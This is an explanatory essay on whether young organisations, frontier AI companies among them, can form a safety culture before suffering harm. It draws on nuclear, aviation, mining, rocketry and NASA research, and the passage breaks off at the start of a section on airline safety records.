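# Can a new company build a safety culture before anything has gone wrong?

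## What a safety culture is and what the question asks

A safety culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation's members treat danger when nobody is checking. The idea comes from the nuclear power industry, and people who run or study airlines, railways, hospitals and oil platforms have since taken it up. Accident investigators look for it after something has gone badly wrong, while inspectors have the harder task of trying to find it beforehand.

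Much of what researchers know about safety cultures comes from organisations that had been running for decades and had often already hurt people. A company in its first years has little history and perhaps no accident to learn from. Can it have a safety culture, or must it wait for a disaster? The question matters most at present for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them are young, and their leaders describe the stakes as very high. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) note in *Affirmative safety* that the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

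### A term from Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), reviewed the accident that year and used the phrase "safety culture" in its summary report. The group used the phrase again in 1988, in a document on basic principles for power plants, and then devoted a report to it, the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which specialists call INSAG-4. By then the phrase had spread through the nuclear literature, but the group conceded that there was no consensus on what it meant.

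The group's definition has lasted. A safety culture is an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant, "as an overriding priority", "receive the attention warranted by their significance". "Characteristics and attitudes" covers both an organisation's structure (who reports to whom, who pays for training) and the state of mind of its people. "Warranted by their significance" means the attention should be proportionate, so a plant that treats every loose handrail as an emergency has also got something wrong.

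Two further claims in the 1991 report matter for new companies. The first is that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. The second is that attitudes are invisible, so anyone judging them has to rely on visible signs. The group expected every manager to insist, "But this is what we do already", so it added pages of detailed questions for self-examination and warned against using them as a yes/no checklist.

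The definition names a result (safety issues get the attention they deserve) but doesn't specify what produces it. Others have filled this gap differently. *What is safety culture?*, by the British rail safety body RSSB, lists several rival definitions, from "the way we do things around here" to "a safety ethic", and concludes that no universal one exists.

### Underneath the visible practices

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, defined a culture as what a group has learned over its history while solving the problems of surviving and working together. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014), a paper for an IAEA meeting, separates three levels of culture: visible practices, which he calls artefacts; stated values, which members say they believe in; and unspoken assumptions, which members have held for so long that they no longer notice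 them. When practices and stated values conflict, an assumption is usually the reason. Most American organisations, for instance, praise teamwork but pay people individually, because they assume that only an individual can be held responsible for what happens.

Schein describes a consultant who uncovers a group of workers' assumptions about safety by asking them what the important rules are, whether it is ever all right to break them, and, if so, why. For example, electricity workers in New York took off their safety glasses in manholes on hot days because the glasses steamed up and they could not see. They knew the rule, but they also knew they could not get the job done if they followed it.

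On this account a new company has very little culture of its own, because its members have not yet solved many problems together. But Schein finds at least three subcultures in every organisation, those of executives, engineers and operators, and traces them to occupations found across companies. A new firm therefore starts with what its people learned to take for granted in their previous jobs.

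James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, broke safety culture into parts that managers can work on. In *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998), he equates a safe culture with an informed one, whose members understand the current hazards and "do not forget to be afraid". Much of the information they need has to come from people who admit their own slips, so an informed culture needs a reporting culture. Reason lists what persuades people to report: confidentiality, an office that collects reports but cannot discipline anyone, quick and useful feedback, and forms that are easy to fill in. Trust matters more than any of these, and it depends on a just culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still punished for recklessness.

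The line between blameless and blameworthy acts is less obvious than it sounds. Reason considers three technicians who each miss a crack in an aircraft's fuselage at night. The first fetched the work stand and bright lights but still missed it. The second strolled under the aircraft with a torch to save effort. The third wanted to do the job properly, but the stand was broken, the lights were missing, the shift was short-handed and the aircraft was about to leave, so he used a torch too. The second and third both broke the procedure, but Reason blames only the second, because the third was making do with conditions for which the company was responsible.

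Reason's wider scheme has two more parts. In a flexible culture, whoever understands the problem best makes the decisions in an emergency, whatever their rank. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right lessons from its reports and makes changes based on them.

None of these parts requires an accident. Reason was writing about industries with too few accidents "to steer by". Fatal crashes in commercial aviation had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years, and at such low rates year-to-year changes are mostly noise. His substitute is near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, which he calls "free lessons". A company must be operating something before it can have near misses.

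### Two firms with one policy

Suppose two companies have identically worded safety policies. Any engineer may halt a launch on safety grounds, and nobody may penalise her for it. At each company, an engineer halts a launch the night before because she cannot explain a test result. The launch is delayed by three weeks, and the test turns out to have been faulty.

At one company, the head of product thanks her in front of everyone and asks her to help repair the test. At the other, nobody punishes her, since that would break the policy, but the launch team stops inviting her to its meetings, and by spring she is working on something else. An inspector who read the documents would find no difference between the two firms, but the next engineer with a puzzling test result would know how each firm had treated her.

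In Schein's terms, the stated values match but the unspoken assumptions do not. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the difference a little more precisely in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from past disasters. They distinguish between allowing people to raise a concern and agreeing beforehand that the concern will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue the point again each time with a launch date approaching.

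The example also helps to separate a safety culture from four things that people mistake for it.

A safety research team produces findings, and a company's safety culture shows in what the rest of the company does with them. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed rising interest rates would hurt the bank. According to Kroll and colleagues, the bank responded by changing the risk model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates had risen and the bank collapsed.

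A **written policy** is a stated value. Both firms in the example had one.

A sincere founder is only one person, and what happened to the engineer depended on her launch team. Schein holds that founders' values do turn into shared assumptions, but only if the group survives and thrives with them. He also notes that executives can misread their own priorities. One told him that he wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" without noticing that cost was his real concern.

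A young firm would usually have a clean record with or without good habits, because it has not operated for long.

### Can any culture prevent the worst accidents?

Even the better of the two firms may be fooling itself, and in some technologies serious accidents may happen regardless of how people behave. Two groups of researchers have argued about this since the 1980s.

Karlene Roberts and her colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations, including US Navy aircraft carriers, that run hazardous and complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect. They called these high reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, members of such organisations attend to small irregularities, value maintenance as much as novelty, and give several people overlapping duties so that they check one another. Karl Weick, an organisational theorist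 of the same school, described safety as a "dynamic non-event". People constantly make adjustments to keep things stable, and when they succeed nothing visible happens, so it is easy to conclude that the adjustments were unnecessary.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who began from the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, was much more pessimistic. His normal accident theory concerns systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that accidents in such systems are normal, because the design leads to them sooner or later even when every part works and every operator does as instructed. He also saw a dilemma for managers, since complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict drill directed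 from the centre, and an organisation cannot train people for both. Roberts's school answered that aircraft carriers do manage both, because authority moves to the people closest to the problem when the deck gets busy.

Neither side can settle the matter with its own evidence. The reliability researchers chose organisations for their good records, so their cases show that long safe runs happen, but not that the organisations' habits caused them. An aircraft carrier also draws on a navy's long experience, which a start-up lacks. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because an accident could still follow any safe run.

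Reason takes a position between them. He accepts Perrow's view that nobody can comprehend the whole of such a system, and that some weaknesses will escape attention even where the culture is excellent. But he believes a culture changes how the organisation deals with the weaknesses it already knows about. Kroll and colleagues think these weaknesses matter most. Before Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, people knew of the hazards and did not act on them. Hindsight weakens this evidence somewhat, because people don't write books about known hazards that never led to disaster. Still, if a good share of disasters are of this kind, a safety culture could help prevent many of them, even if Perrow is right about the rest.

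Kroll and colleagues raise a different objection that applies directly to new companies. Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, they warn against engineers' habit of treating culture as a tool they can install. Culture shapes which actions people find thinkable and legitimate, but it doesn't carry them out. A culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation has decided to accept a small loss now to avoid a large one later. The same condition applies to objections from the official critics some firms appoint. In experiments on teams, an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the others could tell that the dissent was a procedural exercise.

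This warning is fair, but it proves less than it may seem to. Reason distinguishes between the culture that an organisation *is* (its members' beliefs) and the culture that it *has* (its structures, controls and policies). He agrees that one can hardly argue adults into new beliefs, but thinks that doing something regularly under the right controls can lead people to believe in it. Schein also expects safer behaviour to become habit and then culture. If they are right, a founder can introduce safety practices on the first day but not a safety culture, which may then grow if the company keeps up the practices when they are expensive. Neither offers data on how long that takes.

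### How people measure it

Surveys are the cheapest way to find out whether a company has got that far. They measure safety climate, which is what employees say at a given moment about how seriously their organisation takes safety. A later review, *How is safety climate formed* (He, 2019), describes climate as a robust predictor of safety outcomes, citing several meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones). The size of the effect needs closer examination.

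In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from studies that measured it afterwards. Where climate came first, the corrected correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24, from 11 results. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one, so −0.24 means that climate accounts for about 6% of the variation in injuries.) Where injuries came first, the correlation with later climate was −0.29, from 10 results. They concluded that injuries predict climate better than climate predicts injuries, but the two confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Sharon Clarke had also found the opposite in a 2006 meta-analysis, with a stronger correlation when climate came first (−0.33) than when injuries did (−0.22). The difference is therefore weak evidence about which predicts the other better.

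The more interesting finding is that the effect runs in both directions. If injuries lower climate scores, a firm's good scores may partly reflect its lack of injuries. In these studies, injuries were associated with a worse climate afterwards, which is not what one would expect if organisations learned to care about safety by harming people. The studies cannot settle that point, since a firm with a poor climate all along would produce the same figures.

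The more committed to safety employees thought management was, the fewer injuries followed (−0.30), and this was the only aspect of climate whose effect held up across different settings. Higher ratings of safety procedures predicted more injuries (+0.19). That figure comes from four small samples and is probably noise, but it doesn't support the idea that good documents are enough.

Surveys have other weaknesses. The injuries in question are mostly slips, trips and days off work, and Reason warns that such individual accidents differ in kind from organisational ones, which have many causes and can devastate people who had nothing to do with the operation. An AI company worries about organisational accidents. Beus and colleagues also cite an audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries in the United States go unreported. Surveys predict injuries less well as the period in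 question lengthens. In *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, manufacturing workers answered the same questionnaire twice, a year apart, and the change in their scores did not necessarily match the change in how safely they worked.

Interviews reveal more about a culture. Schein prefers to interview groups, because a culture belongs to a group and its members often discover gaps between their values and their practices as they talk. The method requires a skilled interviewer and people who feel free to speak, and it doesn't produce a score for comparing companies.

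Wasil and colleagues describe how the IAEA audits safety culture at nuclear plants. Teams of outside experts watch the work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and review the organisation's past decisions. The past decisions are probably the most informative evidence, because they show what the organisation did when safety conflicted with other goals. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators could similarly require AI developers to give evidence of their safety culture or score well enough in an independent assessment.

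Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposing that auditors examine the whole company, with access to governance records and staff. They argue that interviews can reveal a habit of cutting corners that no test of a model would. They also found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of AI companies focused on what the models could do and rarely covered safety culture.

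They also note that audits can go wrong because auditors tend to examine what is easy to read, which may not be where the risk is. Reason gives an example from the Victorian navy. In the long peace after 1860, British captains won promotion by how brightly their ships shone, so crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and filed and polished them until they gleamed but no longer kept out water.

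### Four kinds of inexperience

People who doubt that a company can have a safety culture "without prior product experience" may be thinking of any of four situations, and the doubt is much stronger in some than in others.

A company with no product can have policies and good intentions, but nobody there has yet stopped a launch, so nobody knows what would happen to someone who did. Any claim about its safety culture is therefore a prediction. An AI company is in this position only until its first release, and perhaps not even that long, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

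The standard example of a firm with no accident of its own is a new airline. It has passengers, daily operations and near misses, and it can read about every crash at other airlines. Frontier AI companies also started in this position, but the established ones are no longer in it. Brundage and colleagues count at least two that had research secrets stolen by the start of 2026.

The founders of most frontier AI companies came largely from research and software and had never run a hazardous operation. Elon Musk, who ran a rocket company and a car company before he started xAI, is the obvious exception. A company can hire people with that experience, but whether anyone listens to them still depends on its culture.

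A company whose technology has no accident record has no accident reports to read and nobody to hire who has been through an accident. Researchers disagree about whether AI is such a technology. Kroll and colleagues say it is not, citing a medical algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of need, and the Uber test car that killed a woman in 2018. They see in both the familiar failures of older industries, and they decline to discuss disasters from hypothetical future systems. Wasil and colleagues are concerned with those disasters, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and systems that escape human control, for which there is no accident record.

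A record also helps only those who get to see it. The Soviet nuclear industry had had accidents for decades, but according to Grigori Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer quoted by Reason, the stations did not tell each other about them for 35 years, and nobody applied the experience. Reason concludes that the operators at Chernobyl "had never learned to be afraid".

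## The claim that safety cultures form only after harm

Many people go further than Reason and think that an organisation learns to be afraid only from its own accidents. If so, a new company cannot have a safety culture, however sensible its founders are, because nothing has frightened its people yet.

In a 2023 preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, the catastrophic-risk researcher David Manheim uses American nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as his model for how an industry acquires a safety culture. Investigators found fault with the industry's culture as well as its equipment, the public was alarmed, and large reforms followed. One reader of the preprint, who had been looking into the history, drew the stronger conclusion that people start to care about safety only after a loss, usually of human life.

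The strong version has four steps:

1. Every known safety culture arose after a loss.
2. This is no coincidence, because losses supply what changes people's habits: feedback about what is dangerous, fear of a repeat, and pressure from outsiders.
3. A new company has had no losses.
4. A new company will therefore lack a safety culture.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the further claim that only losses can provide feedback, fear and pressure, and there may be other sources. "Loss" is also ambiguous, because a new company that has had no accidents itself may belong to an industry that has had many.

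Manheim adds several reasons to expect a safety culture to be harder to build in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. People in AI disagree about what the risks are, which makes it hard to share a habit of caution. Pilots and plant operators may be hurt when something goes wrong, whereas most harms from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. (The serious incidents at AI companies in 2026 have made these harms a little less remote.) Other industries maintain their safety cultures with checklists and drills for known hazards, but few AI risks can be handled this way. AI companies also took their norms from academia, where few researchers ask whether their work is dangerous, and from start-ups, which value speed.

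Manheim also thinks that cultures are hard to change once they have started. If so, a disaster is less likely to put things right, since by then the company will have had years to settle into its habits. He recommends that AI companies analyse future risks, pay people to attack their systems (red-teaming) and submit to audits without waiting for a disaster, in the hope that such exercises can become the routines AI lacks.

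### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor had been in commercial service for three months. At about four that morning, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. They thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped and nobody died.

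President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. That October it reported that the fundamental problems lay with people and organisations more than with equipment. The commission thought that after years of operation without hurting any member of the public, the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had become a conviction, which was why nobody had taken steps that could have prevented the accident. Within months the industry had founded a body through which nuclear operators inspect one another.

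So far this is what the claim predicts, and an incident 18 months earlier supports it further. At Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, a relief valve had also stuck open, and the operators had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power, and someone spotted the valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos urging new instructions for operators, but the memos stalled inside the company. People already had the information they needed, but they acted on it only after the core melted in the later accident.

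Other details of Three Mile Island, the supposed prototype, fit the claim less well. The accident killed nobody, so death is not a requirement. More importantly, it happened at one company, but dozens of others that had not been harmed had to reform because of it. Union Electric of Missouri, for example, had never had a nuclear accident when it started its only reactor in 1984, but it operated from the start under rules and inspections that Three Mile Island had brought about.

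Accident reports are also poor evidence that safety cultures arise only after losses, because the government commissions that write them study companies that have had accidents. Suppose that 20 of 100 companies have good habits from the start and never have a serious accident. Of the other 80, ten have a serious accident, and five of those reform. A historian who works from accident reports will find the five safety cultures that formed after harm and miss the 20 that existed from the start.

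The historical record is therefore consistent with early safety cultures, but it doesn't show that they exist, because the 20 quiet companies might just have been lucky. High reliability organisations also provide limited evidence, since most have histories of serious accidents. Karlene Roberts admired the US Navy's aircraft carriers in the 1980s, but the Navy had lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone. Its submarine safety programme followed the sinking of the *Thresher* in 1963. The best-known exception is the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering before it had hurt anyone.

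### How much organisations learn from failure

Rather than collect more stories, several researchers have counted accidents across whole industries to see whether a failure makes the next one less likely.

The largest effect comes from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) studied fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. According to Brigham Young University, where Peter Madsen taught, the sample included 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine fell by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded, and about five years after the accident the mine was as dangerous as before.

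Madsen could not determine from his data why the mines became safer. He suspected that the deaths reminded people to follow precautions they already had, and that this memory was lost as workers left, since 37% of workers in the industry changed each year. If he is right, the mines gained a few years of alertness rather than a safety culture. These workers were also beside the hazard every day, so Manheim's point about personal exposure can't be a complete explanation. A given mine could expect a fatal accident only about once in 250 years, so if each accident brings five years of extra care, a typical mine takes that care 2% of the time.

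Rockets fail much more often. Madsen and Vinit Desai's *Failing to Learn?* (2010), summarised in strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, covers more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. It used a logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's past record altered its chance of failing next time. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail again than organisations that never had. The model also accounted for forgetting. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stay constant, half the benefit of a failure remains after six years, while about 12% of the benefit of a success remains after two.

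Launch organisations forget more slowly than the mines, perhaps because they investigate and write up their failures. Even so, the industry's failure rate has hardly changed in 50 years, and more than 5% of orbital launches still fail.

The effect of past trouble is much smaller among airlines. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) used data on 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. It tested whether the number of events an airline had in the previous three years predicted its later rate. The average rate was about four events per 100,000 departures, and each additional recent event lowered the later rate by 0.04, or about 1% of that average.

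The variety of causes mattered far more than the number of events. When the causes of an airline's past events were more varied by one standard deviation, its later rate was lower by 1.66 events per 100,000 departures, roughly two fifths of the average. An executive told Haunschild and Sullivan how this can work. His airline had one accident because a pilot took off without de-icing and another because mechanics forgot to replace engine covers. Each could be blamed on one careless person. The airline noticed that everyone was hurrying to leave on time only when it considered the two accidents together.

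In this study, airlines whose past events had been more severe also went on to have more events, by about 2.2 per 100,000 departures for each step on a four-step scale. This does not prove that severe accidents teach nothing, because badly run airlines probably have both worse accidents and more of them. But it fits poorly with the idea that airlines learn through fear. However, Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet (2018), in their review of the field, *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, conclude that recent, costly and well-publicised accidents reduce later failures most. Haunschild and Sullivan also left about a third of the cases out of their main analysis, because the airline had had no events for three years and there were no causes to measure. The main analysis therefore compared troubled airlines only with each other, and cannot show what an untroubled airline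 had learned.

Research on railways suggests that a company can learn from other companies' accidents. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin studied the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. They found that when a railway's accident rate moved away from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railways. In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), Dahlin and Baum studied the same industry and period and found that railways learned more from others' accidents than from their own, largely because outside agencies investigated the accidents and issued recommendations and rules.

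A fatal accident at one coal mine reduced the risk at any other by only 2.5% to 3%, according to BYU. But a mine could learn from about 39 fatal accidents a year across the industry, while it had one of its own only every 250 years. Individuals can also learn from other people's failures. In a study that Dahlin and colleagues describe, heart surgeons improved after other surgeons' failed operations, and they improved more from their own successes than from their own failures. The likely reason is that people blame their own failures on bad luck and other people's on mistakes.

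The example of the surgeons is a reason not to conclude that people never learn from success. Madsen and Desai found that organisations in rocketry learned little from it, but allowed that organisations in other fields might, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Small failures led to little learning in either coal mining or rocketry. A minor accident at a coal mine lowered the risk of a fatal one by 7% for only a year, and launch organisations learned little from near misses.

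### Harmed and none the wiser

If harm produced safety cultures by itself, hospitals should have excellent ones, since they see more accidental deaths than almost any other workplace. Manheim lists them with airlines and nuclear plants as places that understand the need for safety. But Dahlin and colleagues report that over about 25 years, the risk of dying in a car accident fell by 50% and the risk of train accidents by 70%, while the reported risk of dying from a hospital error rose by 350%. Better counting explains part of the rise and the numbers are disputed, but the researchers see little or no improvement in hospital safety.

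One reason organisations fail to learn from accidents is that blaming a person is easier than looking for a cause. Charles Perrow, cited by Dahlin and colleagues, reported that investigators had blamed operators for 70% to 80% of industrial accidents. A second look found operators responsible for only 30% to 40%. Once the company has dismissed the operator, the matter seems closed. There can also be too many failures to learn from, as Dahlin and Chuang (2025) observe in *Conclusions*, and organisations that do learn may then take their safety for granted. Cooke (2003) suspected that every disaster inquiry had recommended ways to prevent a repeat, and asked why similar disasters keep happening.

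### Challenger and Columbia

NASA is the best-documented case of an organisation that had an accident, reformed, and then had another in much the same way. Before the first of these accidents, it had lost three astronauts to a launch-pad fire in 1967.

The space shuttle took off with the help of two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in sections. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between sections. Engineers designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but it did so on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981.

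The engineers measured the damage, ran tests, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more rubber and still seal, and noted that the second ring was a spare. They classed the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of the original requirement that there be none. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found that soot had blown past a first ring. That spring, gas burned through the first ring in another joint and damaged the spare. NASA imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for flight after flight.

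The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures for accepting risk, and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. She rejected the popular account that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. This makes the problem harder to solve, because every shuttle flight had anomalies, most of which never hurt anyone, and NASA could never have flown if it had stopped for all of them.

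On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching *Challenger* below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers objected that the evidence linking cold to damage was weak. As presented, it was weak, because the discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which included warm launches as well as cold ones. The presidential commission that later investigated the accident added the undamaged flights, and the pattern became obvious. All four launches below 65°F had damage, but only three of the 20 warmer ones did. People normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they couldn't. A Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds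 after launch, killing all seven people on board.

NASA then responded as an organisation that learns from harm should. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at headquarters, and the next 87 flights returned safely.

Meanwhile, foam insulation kept falling off the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, but it had done so since the first flight. Technicians had always been able to repair the damage, so people came to think of foam as a maintenance problem. Investigators later found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece dented one of *Atlantis*'s boosters. *Endeavour* flew the next month, before engineers had finished looking into it. On 16 January 2003 a piece from the same part of the tank struck *Columbia*'s left wing. Engineers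 asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers turned them down because they believed foam was not a danger to the flight. Again the engineers had to prove that something was wrong. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

*Atlantis* and *Columbia* had the same fault, but the reactions differed. Desai, quoted by University of Colorado Denver, attributes the difference to how the two missions ended. The *Atlantis* mission counted as a success, so there was little follow-up. After *Columbia*, according to strategy+business, a commission went through 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

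The *Columbia* investigators thought that NASA had never dealt with the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. The safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and managers were working towards a deadline for the space station. If NASA had retained 89% of its knowledge each year, the rate from the launch study, about 14% of what it learned in 1986 would have been left after 17 years. But NASA did not forget everything at the same rate. The lesson about the joint lasted until the shuttle retired because engineers had built it into the hardware, while the lesson about warning signs that had not yet led to harm existed only in people's habits and did not last.

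### Two nuclear disasters after the reforms

The two worst accidents in the history of nuclear power, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, both happened after Three Mile Island. There were hundreds of reactors in the world, and no American power reactor has melted down since 1979, so this doesn't show that the reforms failed. But it does show how people running other plants can fail to learn from an accident.

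The trouble at Chernobyl was partly secrecy and partly a delay in fixing a known flaw. In 1983, tests on a reactor of the same type at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of lowering it. The designers told other plants and promised modifications, but they had not made them by April 1986, when the operators at Chernobyl tried to shut their reactor down.

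Japanese companies had much better access to information about other people's accidents, and Japan had its own in 1999, when two workers died at a fuel plant in Tokaimura. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers put off building defences and asked outside experts to study the question further. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami roughly as high as the engineers had calculated flooded the plant. Reading about others' accidents does not guarantee that a company will learn from them.

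### Near misses can make people bolder

Near misses seem to be an exception to this claim, because people can learn from them without the harm. James Reason called them free lessons, but people first have to recognise them as lessons.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked participants, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much higher than the one whose mission failed.

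In another experiment, participants drove an imaginary rover across Mars and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm or stop and wait. All of them knew the odds of damage. Those who had heard that the rover had already come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Since the odds were fixed, the rover's earlier luck had no bearing on the next storm, and their extra confidence was a mistake. In a real company the odds are unknown, so surviving a hazard several times is some evidence that it is less dangerous than people feared. NASA's engineers reasoned this way about O-rings. It is hard to know how much evidence a few escapes provide, and people seem to overestimate it.

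A near miss is more likely to prompt caution when the danger is obvious. Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin (2012) asked people about preparing for hurricanes. Participants who read that earlier storms had left their house undamaged became less inclined to protect themselves. The effect weakened or reversed if the description added a vivid sign of what might have happened, such as a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern among US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of danger.

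Dahlin and colleagues report a study in which banks learned more from other banks' near failures than from their outright failures, because a bank that recovers can still explain how it did so. But banks know when they have nearly failed, and other errors can be harder to notice. Dahlin told Copenhagen Business School that people tend to assume a good outcome means nobody made an error, when most errors do not lead to failures.

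### How much of the argument is left

Large public reforms usually follow accidents, but this does not show that every known safety culture arose after a loss. Accident reports could not have recorded whether companies without accidents had good habits all along.

The pessimists are partly right about how losses affect people's habits. Failures make later failures less likely, dramatically so in coal mines, and small warnings are a poor substitute unless people can see how close the danger came. But the effect can disappear within five years, it is slight among airlines, and hospitals and NASA show that an organisation can suffer repeated failures without becoming safer. The evidence does not support the stronger claim the argument needs, that only a company's own losses can change its people's habits, and the railway studies are direct evidence against it.

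Like most coal mines in most decades, a new company has had no losses. But it also has few employees who remember an accident, and its first years will probably consist of successes and unrecognised near misses, which tend to make people bolder. It is therefore likely to be less careful than its founders believe, unless something other than its own accidents keeps it careful. If the strong version of the argument were right, nothing else could do so, and new firms in dangerous industries would have clearly worse records than old ones almost everywhere.

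## How the safety records of new firms compare with those of established ones

American airlines offer the best test of that prediction. Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares, and it had not admitted a new trunk line (a large national carrier) for decades. The Airline Deregulation Act ended that system, and dozens of new companies started flying alongside airlines that dated from the 1930s. Old and new airlines used the same airports and had the same safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the government counted their flights and accidents.

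### Three crashes

The most alarming comparison is in *Airline Safety* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989), which found that from 1979 to 1986 the new jet carriers had about twelve times the death risk per flight of the established trunk lines, although most of the new carriers had killed nobody. Death risk per flight is the chance that a passenger who picks a flight and a seat at random will die in a crash, so a crash that kills a quarter of the passengers counts a quarter as much as one that kills everyone on board.

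*Fear of Flying*, Rose's 1991 review of the research, gives the same study's results as 1 in 870,000 flights for new carriers and 1 in 11.8 million for established ones. The ratio is nearly 14, most likely because Rose's established group includes smaller regional jet airlines as well as the trunk lines. Higgins's 1987 thesis, an earlier version of the study also called *Airline Safety*, gives 1 in 854,980 for 17 new carriers and about 1 in 10.6 million for the established ones, a ratio of twelve.

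All of these ratios depend on three accidents. In January 1982 an Air Florida jet crashed on take-off from Washington, killing 70 of its 74 passengers. Later that month two of the 196 passengers on a World Airways flight died in a landing accident at Boston. In September 1985 a Midwest Express jet crashed on take-off and killed all 31 passengers.

Higgins calculated how likely this would be if the new airlines were as safe as the established ones. At the established airlines' rate, the new airlines' 1.67 million flights would have produced an average of 0.158 major crashes. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives an 85% chance of no major crash and about a 1% chance of two or more, and the new airlines had the equivalent of two. Bad luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is very uncertain, since the ratio would have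 been six with one fewer of the deadliest crashes.

The size of the gap also depends on how one counts. In Higgins's data, three of the new carriers' 1.67 million flights ended in a fatal accident, compared with nine of the established carriers' 39.8 million, so the new carriers' rate was eight times as high. The ratio rises to twelve when the share of people on board who were killed is taken into account, because that share was larger in the new carriers' accidents. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, also counted fatal accidents and found a ratio of four, but their new group included airlines such as Southwest, which had flown within a single state for years before deregulation. They described the excess as three accidents where one might have been expected.

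Rose points out that World Airways had run charter flights before deregulation, and asks whether it belongs with People Express, which was a new company, or with Pacific Southwest, which had flown within California since 1948. The answer matters for judging whether young airlines are more dangerous, because World was not young and had two of the accidents in Rose's data for 1981 to 1985.

### Beyond fatal crashes

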